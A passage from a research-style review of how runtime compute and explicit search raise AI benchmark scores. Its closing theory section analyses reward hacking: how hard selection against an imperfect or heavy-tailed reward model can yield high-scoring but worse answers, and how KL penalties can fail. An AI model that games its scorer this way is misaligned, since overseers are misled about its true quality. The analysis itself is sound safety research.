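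In Google's AI co-mathematician (2026), mathematicians direct a group of agents that search the literature, run computations and attempt proofs, and the system records failed hypotheses. It has no single evaluation function. Some of the scoring comes from proof checkers or calculations and some from the judgement of agents and people, so its search is only partly explicit.

### The same model with different budgets

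The amount of compute and the software around a model can change its score a great deal. On ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.9% of tasks with a limit of two hours per task and 33.7% with six hours. The launch page lists a BrowseComp score of 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the table on that page shows that this was ultra's score and that a single agent scored 90.4%.

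*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested seven models on simulated networks with different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On one network, which requires a 32-step attack, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released about 18 months later. In these tests, newer models made a much larger difference than ten times the tokens. But the newer models had learned to use long chains of thought, so part of their advantage may depend on runtime compute too.

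In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős runs of September 2026, AI solved 2 of the 68 problems under the fixed budget. Across all attempts, the reported number was 5, at a cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. The larger number comes from more spending and more chances to succeed, so it doesn't show what any one configuration can reliably do.

The largest gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.78%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The second harness used features OpenAI designed for managing context, the text a model can draw on at any moment. Better memory may have let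 Astra keep track of what it had learned about a puzzle, or the harness may have let it use its compute more productively. The two scores don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show how much Astra's reported recurrent depth contributed, because both runs used it if the report is correct.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Noam Brown proposed replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute. Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture* summarises a Stanford lecture in which Brown similarly complained that a fixed score doesn't show the inference budget behind it. Such curves would make comparisons fairer, but they wouldn't show how a model used the compute. A model that uses ten million tokens might write one very long chain, restart a hundred times, or divide the tokens among 16 agents, and the curve could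 look the same.

Comparisons between successive models are even harder to interpret because companies change several things at once. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* credits improvements in the model, the way OpenAI runs it, and the harness. To measure how much explicit search contributes, a developer would have to hold the model and total compute fixed and change only how the system generates and selects its options. The o1-ioi result comes close, since the 213 and 156 points came from the same samples. No company has published an equivalent test for ultra, Deep Think or Grok 4 Heavy.

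In the table below, "explicit" means that a separate procedure does the selecting, and "learned" means that any search happens within a trained policy's chain of thought.

| System | Source of proposals | Source of scores | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | one chain | the model's own judgement | learned, according to OpenAI |
| o3 | one chain; 1,024 samples per problem in the IOI test | the model's judgement and code it runs; contest grading in the IOI test | learned, with explicit selection in the IOI test |
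| o1-ioi | 10,000 samples per subtask | tests and a learned scorer | explicit |
| GPT-5.6, effort settings up to max | apparently one chain | the model's judgement and tools it uses | learned, as far as disclosed |
| GPT-5.6, pro mode | undisclosed | undisclosed | unknown |
| GPT-5.6, ultra | four agents by default | the primary agent, when it combines results | unknown; mainly division of work |
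| Gemini Deep Think | parallel lines of thought | undisclosed | unknown |
| Grok 4 Heavy | parallel attempts | undisclosed | unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high-compute test | several fixes per problem | visible tests and a scoring model | explicit |
| GPT-6 Astra | one model, reportedly with recurrent depth | undisclosed | unknown |
| System by Samadi and colleagues | many samples from gpt-oss-120b | grouping by behaviour, then ranking | explicit |
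| AlphaProof | a network proposing Lean tactics | Lean and the network's estimates | explicit, with training at test time |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models editing earlier programs | the user's evaluation function | explicit |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b, trained on the problem | an evaluation program | explicit, with training at test time |
| AI co-mathematician | agents and mathematicians | checkers, agents and people | partly explicit |

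## Estimates and forecasts of how much capability comes from runtime compute

AI companies rarely publish measurements of how much of a model's ability comes from runtime compute, so outside researchers estimate it from benchmark scores and token counts. These estimates cover everything a model computes while it answers, not just explicit search. Most of the scores appear to come from a single chain of thought, which involves no explicit search.

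### Better answers and longer answers

Training a model to reason improves its answers for a given length of reasoning and also lets it use much longer chains of thought. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects. He needed a reasoning model and the model it was built from, but companies seldom disclose such pairs. He used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

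Ord plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. The scores of the reasoning model lie close to a straight line, $f(n)$. The older model, which scores $b$ with $n_0$ tokens, falls a little below it. The total gain then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{f(n_0)-b}_{\text{better answers at equal length}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(n_{\max})-f(n_0)}_{\text{longer chains}}$$

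| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains on MATH were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers. Ord points out that a straight line can't continue past 100%, so using one inflates the 92% in particular, but he says longer chains still account for most of the gain with any S-shaped curve. The larger weakness is that he had only one pair of models, both from the same company.

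Anson Ho and Arden Berg had already studied the same pair in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, and credited longer thinking with only about half the gain. They measured the gain in training compute instead of percentage points. First they fitted an S-shaped curve $g$ that relates pre-training compute to benchmark scores among models without reasoning training. If a reasoning model scores $s$, its compute-equivalent gain is

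$$\text{CEG} = \frac{g^{-1}(s)}{C_{\text{base}}}$$

where $g^{-1}(s)$ is the pre-training compute an ordinary model would need for that score, and $C_{\text{base}}$ is what the non-reasoning model actually used. For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA the gain was about 9. For the Claude pair, the central estimate was about 10, with individual results between 1 and 100.

Ho and Berg split the gain by comparing Claude 3.7 with extended thinking off and on. The step from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without thinking contributed about as much as turning thinking on. If the total gain is tenfold, each step multiplies effective training compute by about 3.2.

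Much of the disagreement with Ord comes from how to count the model with thinking off, which still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Ho and Berg credit the benefit of those tokens to training, and Ord credits it to inference. Ord's line for MATH rises 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so answers two to three times as long should add 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training gains raises training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which is most of the way to half. The choice of units and benchmarks may explain the rest of the disagreement.

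Neither split shows what longer chains would achieve without the training. Claude 3.5 probably could not have used thirty times as many tokens well, and most of what the training added appears only when Claude 3.7 writes at length. Ord's 82% is therefore best understood as the share of the gain that requires extra compute on every question. It is also little evidence about explicit search because, as Epoch AI later pointed out, Ord's estimates mostly leave out best-of-N and other uses of runtime compute besides longer reasoning.

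The benefit also varies by task. Ho and Berg found essentially no gain from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked, and a gain of more than five points on most of the others. Models improved little at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photograph. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* that R1 did no better on six realistic AI research tasks than DeepSeek-V3, the company's model without long reasoning. One possible reason is that DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1, as Ho and Berg note in a footnote. V3 may therefore already have had some of the benefit, in which case comparing the two models understates what reasoning added.

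### The returns to more reinforcement learning

Later in October 2025, Ord asked in *How Well Does RL Scale?* what happens when a company applies more reinforcement learning to a model that already reasons. He went back to the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis, which by his reading spans a factor of about 100.

A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a little over 16 points per tenfold. Since the slope is about half as steep, Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much of it. (His rounded readings actually give about 4,000, so the figure is very approximate.)

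A chart from the launch of o3 roughly fits this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Ord also compared the models at different token budgets. He found that giving o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

He then combined this with the exchange rate between training and inference from Hex and from Epoch AI's work. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. By his estimate, the same gain would take about 1,000 times more inference, or 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

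Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first because companies had used so little of it. If it took 1% as much compute as pre-training for o1 and 10% for o3, the tenfold increase raised total training compute by only about 9%. Once it equals pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase raises the total by a factor of

$$\frac{1+10}{1+1} = 5.5$$

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that extra inference is often the more efficient way to improve results on a task the model can already solve. But it advises taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord read the slopes from a few points on axes without numbers.

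The slope also depends on the training method. In one study that Epoch AI cites, an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. That study used far less compute than o1, so it doesn't give a figure for frontier models, but it shows that the estimate is fragile. Doubling the slope in o1's chart would reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost. Since then, companies have applied much of their reinforcement learning to new kinds of tasks, and scores on a mathematics competition don't reflect that training.

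### Paying more for a task and doing larger tasks

Rising compute per task may only mean that models are doing bigger tasks. Ryan Greenblatt makes this distinction in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. His test is the cost of the AI as a share of what a person would cost for the same task:

$$r = \frac{\text{cost of the AI}}{\text{cost of a person}}$$

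Suppose one model uses $5 of compute on a job that would take a person an hour and cost $100. Its successor uses $50 of compute on a job that would take a person ten hours and cost $1,000. Compute per task has grown tenfold at constant prices, but $r$ is still 5%, so Greenblatt would not call this inference scaling. If the successor used $400 of compute, $r$ would rise to 40%, and the company could not repeat that kind of gain many times before the model cost more than a person.

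Greenblatt expects each model to have a range of tasks in which cost grows in proportion to task length. Beyond that range, extra compute helps less. In fields where checking is easy, he suggests, eight times the compute might let a model do tasks twice as long, which would quadruple $r$. He suspects that progress in 2025 mostly extended the proportional range, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models probably used much more compute relative to human cost. His charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so this is an informed judgement that still needs measurements. A reader suggested checking whether inference cost doubles faster than the length of tasks models can complete.

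The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* summarises the institute's study of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens an agent needed followed a power law in the time a human expert would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions.

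Between a one-minute task and a one-hour task, human time grows 60-fold and tokens grow roughly 1,000-fold. At a fixed price per token and a fixed hourly wage, $r$ would be about 17 times higher for the longer task. This suggests that long tasks take more compute relative to human effort, contrary to the proportional pattern. But the figures are only orders of magnitude, and they compare different tasks at one point in time. Greenblatt's claim is about successive models, and a new model can lower $r$ for every task.

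OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, which is no longer small compared with a researcher's salary.

Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate without help also rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But these figures, too, combine the number of tasks with the cost of each one, so we can't tell from them whether $r$ rose or how much of the money was spent on search.

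### Costs at the frontier and costs later

Ord expected progress to rely more on inference. He believed that the growth of pre-training had stalled and that reinforcement learning might produce one more jump beyond GPT-5 before it became too expensive. That would leave inference as the main way to turn compute into ability, with a cost that recurs with every use. He also thought that inference gives a model more time for a problem without making it more intelligent. He concluded that progress from compute would be slower than many people had expected.

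Epoch AI replied that the cost may be high only at first. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low effort setting used about 5 million to reach that score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year.

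A task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower rate. Costs fall because smaller models catch up with larger ones, developers train models to reason more concisely, and chips and the software that runs the models improve. Epoch AI doubts that all of this can continue, because models below some size may not work well as general agents. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the savings, since distilled models do better on them than on other work.

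Ord and Epoch AI partly describe different customers. Customers who always want the best available result keep paying for long runs, while those content with last year's best result pay much less.

#### How policies absorb what search finds

Distillation could keep explicit search at the frontier even if it disappears from ordinary use. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem only once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt takes 50,000 tokens. The developer samples 1,000 attempts per problem, using about 50 million tokens, and runs a checker to find the correct ones. It then trains the next model on those solutions. If the training works well, the new model solves such problems in one 50,000-token attempt, and the developer can use the same 50 million tokens to search for solutions to harder problems.

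This is the AlphaZero training loop with language in place of board positions. If it repeats, compute per task stays high on the hardest problems and falls by a factor of a thousand on each kind of problem the model has learned to solve. Explicit search might then account for most of the compute behind new mathematical results but very little of the compute in routine chatbot use. Search would still influence the model's routine answers, because it selected the training examples.

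Parts of this process are already visible. Epoch AI mentions that developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, and that the problems a model can solve without writing any intermediate steps are getting harder at an apparently exponential rate. The second trend doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning, though, and may require larger models. Imitating long chains of reasoning doesn't necessarily involve search either, since the larger model may have produced each chain in a single run.

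#### Training and use across a whole company

Ord writes that by October 2025 major AI companies were starting to use more compute to serve models to customers than to train them. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an analysis in which Epoch AI expected frontier laboratories to use similar amounts for each.

A rough calculation shows why similar amounts make sense. Let $T$ be training compute, $I$ the compute per query and $n$ the number of queries. If performance depends on $\log T + \alpha \log I$, a company reaches a given level with the least total compute when

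$$nI = \alpha T$$

With Ord's exchange rate of $\alpha = 0.7$, total inference compute should be about 70% of training compute, however many queries there are. As the number of queries $n$ grows, the company should train more and use less compute on each query. An even split between training and inference across the company is therefore compatible with rising, steady or falling compute per task, so it isn't evidence for or against more search.

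### Compute beyond what training used

All of these estimates assume that a model can make good use of the extra compute. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, November 2026), James Tillman asks how far a model keeps improving when it uses more compute per task than it did in training. For example, a model trained by reinforcement learning with chains of up to 100,000 tokens might gain nothing from a million. Tillman calls continued improvement beyond the training range compute extrapolation.

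A few unusually long training tasks shouldn't change the answer, so he defines the limit, $N$, with a percentile. At least 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that each use at most $N$ operations. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. If a model keeps improving until it uses 20 times $N$, the ceiling is 20. The slope, $p$, compares the improvement beyond $N$ with the trend below it. If $f$ is the curve fitted to performance below $N$, then at a larger amount of compute $C$,

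$$\text{performance}(C) = f(N) + p\,\big[f(C)-f(N)\big]$$

Suppose a model scores 60% at $N$, and the earlier trend predicts 70% at ten times $N$. If the model scores 65% instead, the slope at that point is 0.5. A slope of zero means no extrapolation, and a slope of 1 means the limit in training made no difference.

Tillman thinks there is "pretty good" evidence that o1 and R1 had no compute extrapolation. He believes that companies began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Independent tests are consistent with this. For example, Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus on science questions, and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do. But outsiders don't know $N$ for any of these models, so they can't tell whether a newer model keeps improving at 100 million tokens because it extrapolates well or because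 its developer trained it on tasks of that length.

The difference affects how much training compute a model needs. With 16 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's recipe for R1, training on chains of a million tokens would take 16 million tokens per question. A model that can't extrapolate must train on chains that long before it can use them, while a model with a ceiling of 20 could train on chains of 50,000 tokens and still use a million when a customer pays for them. The most impressive results could then arrive sooner, and Tillman expects dangerous abilities to become harder to test for, since a test with a modest budget would miss them.

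He forecasts that the ceiling and slope will both improve as models get better at managing their context and companies learn to use more agents together. In many cases he expects a ceiling between 1,000 and 1,000,000, or no ceiling. Mathematics and cybersecurity should come first, where incremental progress is easy to recognise. Other fields may follow as models get better at detecting small differences in quality.

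That last condition has some bearing on search, because a model that works for a thousand times longer than it did in training has to decide which lines of work are making progress, much as a scorer does. But Tillman's definition includes longer chains, more loops through a network's layers and larger groups of agents, and it covers learned methods whether or not they compare options. A high ceiling would therefore not by itself show that a model had become more search-driven.

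### Other trends and forecasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, gives a rough check on how much reasoning matters. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That change came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's began improving twice as fast only in late 2025.

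Some people attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic instead greatly increased reinforcement learning for reasoning, as OpenAI had done earlier. If so, long chains of thought alone were not enough to cause the acceleration, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already producing them in early 2025. The index can't separate the effect of this training from that of the additional tokens, but it suggests that together they roughly doubled the pace of progress.

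Ord's forecast also depended on pre-training having stalled, and OpenAI released data on this on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques harness it. He proposes tracking progress by log-perplexity, the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower value means better prediction.

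*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a perplexity-based measure of OpenAI's internal code, while a later model that began to solve open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47%. The measure leaves out most of the effect of runtime compute, since a chain of thought makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI lists this as one of the measure's weaknesses.

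The data support Ord for the period he was writing about. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning. But pre-training has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but considers possible, partly because OpenAI used little test data.

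Pachocki expects the improvement to continue. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027* reports his forecast that AI-driven research could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training "as soon as 2027". Anthropic has told investors something similar. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown expects improvements in training efficiency to come faster as Claude begins to discover them. A slide attributed to Anthropic's presentation shows training efficiency rising between July 2024 and October 2026, but its vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as illustrative.

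If these forecasts are right, runtime compute could account for a smaller share of new gains even as companies use more of it. A better pre-trained model may need only one short chain of thought to solve a problem that took its predecessor many attempts. But better pre-training could also raise the returns to runtime compute by making longer chains more useful. Pachocki credits GPT-4's level of pre-training with making productive chains of thought possible.

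In 2025, Ho and Berg expected the returns to reasoning to stay high for at least another year, with the largest gains in mathematics, programming and other work that is easy to check. Explicit search also works best on this kind of work. The forecasts from Ord, Epoch AI, Tillman and Pachocki don't cover how much of future runtime compute will go into explicit search.

### What would measure search separately

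OpenAI's early AIME results for o1 come closest to showing how much of the gain comes from search. With a learned scorer choosing among 1,000 chains, o1 scored 81 points higher than GPT-4o, and selection accounts for 19 of those points, or 23%. But selection required a thousand times as much sampling, and OpenAI published no result for a single chain a thousand times longer. Tillman believes o1 could not make use of a chain that long. If so, search was the only way to use the extra compute.

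To fill this gap, a company could publish scores for different combinations of width and depth. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms that humans probably wouldn't have designed* uses these terms for the number of solution paths and the length of each one. If $s(W,D)$ is the score with $W$ paths of $D$ tokens and a scorer that selects among them, the benefit of search at equal compute is

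$$s(W,D) - s(1,WD)$$

The single path should also get whatever compute the scorer used. Suppose one chain of 50,000 tokens scores 50%, one chain of 800,000 tokens scores 60%, and the best of 16 chains of 50,000 tokens scores 68%. The extra compute added 18 points, but only 8 of them depended on search. On another task the long chain might score higher than the best of 16, which would make search's contribution negative.

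Such tests can take little compute. Researchers covered by The Decoder stored many solution paths in advance, then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, invent rules for starting, continuing and abandoning paths. Claude Code could compare thousands of rules without running the language model again. The best rule used about 70% fewer tokens than a vote among 64 full answers, with about the same accuracy. Search can therefore use a smaller share of a system's tokens and still contribute as much to its score.

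Companies would also have to report how their products allocate runtime compute in ordinary use, specifically the share of tokens that goes into scoring and into candidates the system later rejects, broken down by type of task. To answer Tillman's question, they would also need to report the distribution of compute per task in training, which would show when a model is working beyond $N$.

Search within a chain of thought is harder to measure. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) notes that developers don't always share how they trained their major models to explore alternatives and backtrack. Ord's 28 points on MATH could come in good part from this learned search or mostly from longer calculations. Deleting only the abandoned attempts from a sample of chains and counting how many answers change would help show which.

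## Theory: what selecting harder does to an imperfect objective

An answer can get the highest score because it is the best one or because the scorer overrates it. In symbols, its score is

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is the scorer's error. Picking the top answer from a larger set selects for high values of both. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, doesn't specify how much harm this does. That depends on how large the errors can get, whether they are related to true value, and how far the selection moves a system from its original behaviour.

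### How far selection moves a policy

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures distance from the original policy. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after selection, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

It is the average natural logarithm, measured in nats, of how many times more likely the new procedure makes each answer it gives than the old one did. A system that always discards the worse half of its answers doubles the probability of the rest, so it moves $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

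To find the distance for best-of-N, rank every answer the policy might give by its score, on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The distance is then

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to about 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. Going from 1,000 samples to a million takes a thousand times the compute and adds only 6.9 nats.

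*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound, though researchers had often treated it as exact. For example, if a question has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the distance can't exceed 0.69 nats however many samples the system draws. The formula is close to exact when answers vary so much that the same one rarely appears twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound, along with bounds for related measures of distance.

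Best-of-N also can't make any answer more than $N$ times as likely as it is in a single sample, because an answer has to appear among the samples to be selected. If the policy produces an answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a million.

### Going further for the same compute

Tree search can move a policy much further than best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues analyse a simple version that writes an answer in blocks, samples $N$ versions of each block, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. The bound applies once per block. Ten blocks with 16 versions each take about as many tokens as 16 full answers, but the bound rises from 1.8 to 18.4 nats. Best-of-N would need about 250 million full answers to reach the same bound. Any one answer can become at most $16^{10}$ (about a trillion) times more likely, up from 16 times. These are upper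 limits, and the actual distance depends on how much the versions of each block differ.

In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) found a similar advantage in the scores themselves. Their method samples several 100-token openings, completes each one several times, predicts which opening could produce the highest score, and spends the remaining budget on that one. They prove that, in an idealised case with normally distributed scores and a large budget of $N$ samples, the method does at least as well as best-of-N with $N^{1+\gamma}$ samples. By their formula, $\gamma$ is at most 1/8, so a million samples would be guaranteed to match at most about 5.6 million under best-of-N.

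Li and colleagues also tested the method on AIME 2024 problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With 1,000 samples per problem, its total reward-model score was 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-N. But they leave the reward model's errors to future work, so the result shows that the method selects harder for the same compute, not that its answers were better.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy even further, because each round of selection starts from the policy produced by the previous round. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes it reproduce the distribution of the winning answers exactly. In the next round, each of its 16 answers is already as good as the best of 16 from the original policy, and training selects the best of these. After five rounds, a single answer is equivalent to the best of $16^5$, or about a million, from the original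 policy. Real training reproduces the winning answers less precisely and needs many examples.

### When half the gain is real

Suppose that true value and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the two vary equally, true value accounts on average for half of any score. The best-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of 3.5 and an expected true value of 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. Expected true value keeps rising as more answers are sampled, but only half as much as the expected score.

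For other amounts of error, the expected true value of an answer with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the standard deviations of true value and error. If the error varies three times as much as true value, only a tenth of the score is real, but harder selection still helps. The main cost of an imperfect scorer is then wasted compute. A perfect scorer would reach a true value of 2.5 with 100 answers, while the scorer with equal error needs about 3,000.

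True value keeps rising because very large normally distributed errors are rare. An answer could score 8 with a true value of 4 and an error of 4, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 8. The first combination is about nine million times as likely, so a high-scoring answer usually has a high true value as well as a large error.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

Now suppose the scorer has a rare flaw. In one answer out of 1,000, regardless of quality, the error is at least 10, and the chance that it exceeds $x$ is $(10/x)^2$ for any $x \ge 10$. About half of these errors are above 14, and 1% are above 100. All other errors are normally distributed, as before.

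| Answers sampled | Score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | Score, with rare flaw | True value, with rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 17 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 56 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 560 | 0.01 |

With ten samples, the flaw hardly matters. The selected answer's true value peaks between 100 and 200 samples and then falls almost to the average of an unselected answer, while its score keeps rising, faster than before. Among 10,000 answers, about ten have an extreme error, and one of them is nearly always selected.

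These errors have a heavy tail, meaning their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. A score of 20 is then about 1,500 times as likely to come from an average answer (true value 0, error 20) as from an excellent one (true value 4, error 16).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this in general. If error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

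$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

Past a certain point, raising the required score $t$ therefore makes the accepted answers worse, until they are no better than average. If the probability of large errors instead falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, their expected true value rises without limit as $t$ increases. In the intermediate case of an exponential error tail, the expected true value levels off if true value is normally distributed.

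### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often limit how far training moves a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model of people's judgements, they usually maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the original. The purpose is to keep the model writing the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

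Kwa and colleagues show that this protection can fail when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose that under the original policy, for large $x$, one answer in $x^3$ scores above $x$. A score above a million then occurs once in $10^{18}$ answers. If a new policy gives such an answer once in 100,000 times, its average score rises by at least 10. But its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.0003 nats, because the two policies behave the same the other 99,999 times. With still rarer answers, the average score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. A divergence this small can barely change the average true value if true value is light-tailed.

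The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. If training can reinforce only answers the model has sampled, it will hardly ever reinforce one with a probability of $10^{-18}$. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the score, but this can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward has no reason to take very large gains or losses into account.

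### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They used both to score 30,000 random token sequences, and the medium model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the medium model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then used an optimisation method to search directly for high-scoring text. The best result scored about 1.9 above the average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats but raise its average score by only about 0.02.

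Li and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from each of several partial answers and also found upper tails that closely matched a normal distribution. These results are reassuring about best-of-N at ordinary budgets. But a few thousand samples would probably miss a flaw that affects one answer in a million, and a stronger search may still find it. Both studies also measured the whole score rather than the error in it.

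Even when errors are light-tailed, strong selection can lower true quality if the error depends on true value. OpenAI researchers had already found that selecting hard with small reward models lowered true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains the result. For instance, if a reward model overrates confident writing, an answer that leaves out caveats can score higher despite being worse.

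Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and is never heavy-tailed. True value follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer makes no error on very good or very bad answers, but on middling ones, with true values between −1 and 1, its error has a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high score is then far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large error than from an excellent answer. As selection gets harder, the expected true value should tend to 1, not to 0 as the paper says, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest error to reach a given score. Further selection doesn't raise it above 1, although much better answers exist and the scorer rates them perfectly.

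### Objectives that leave something out

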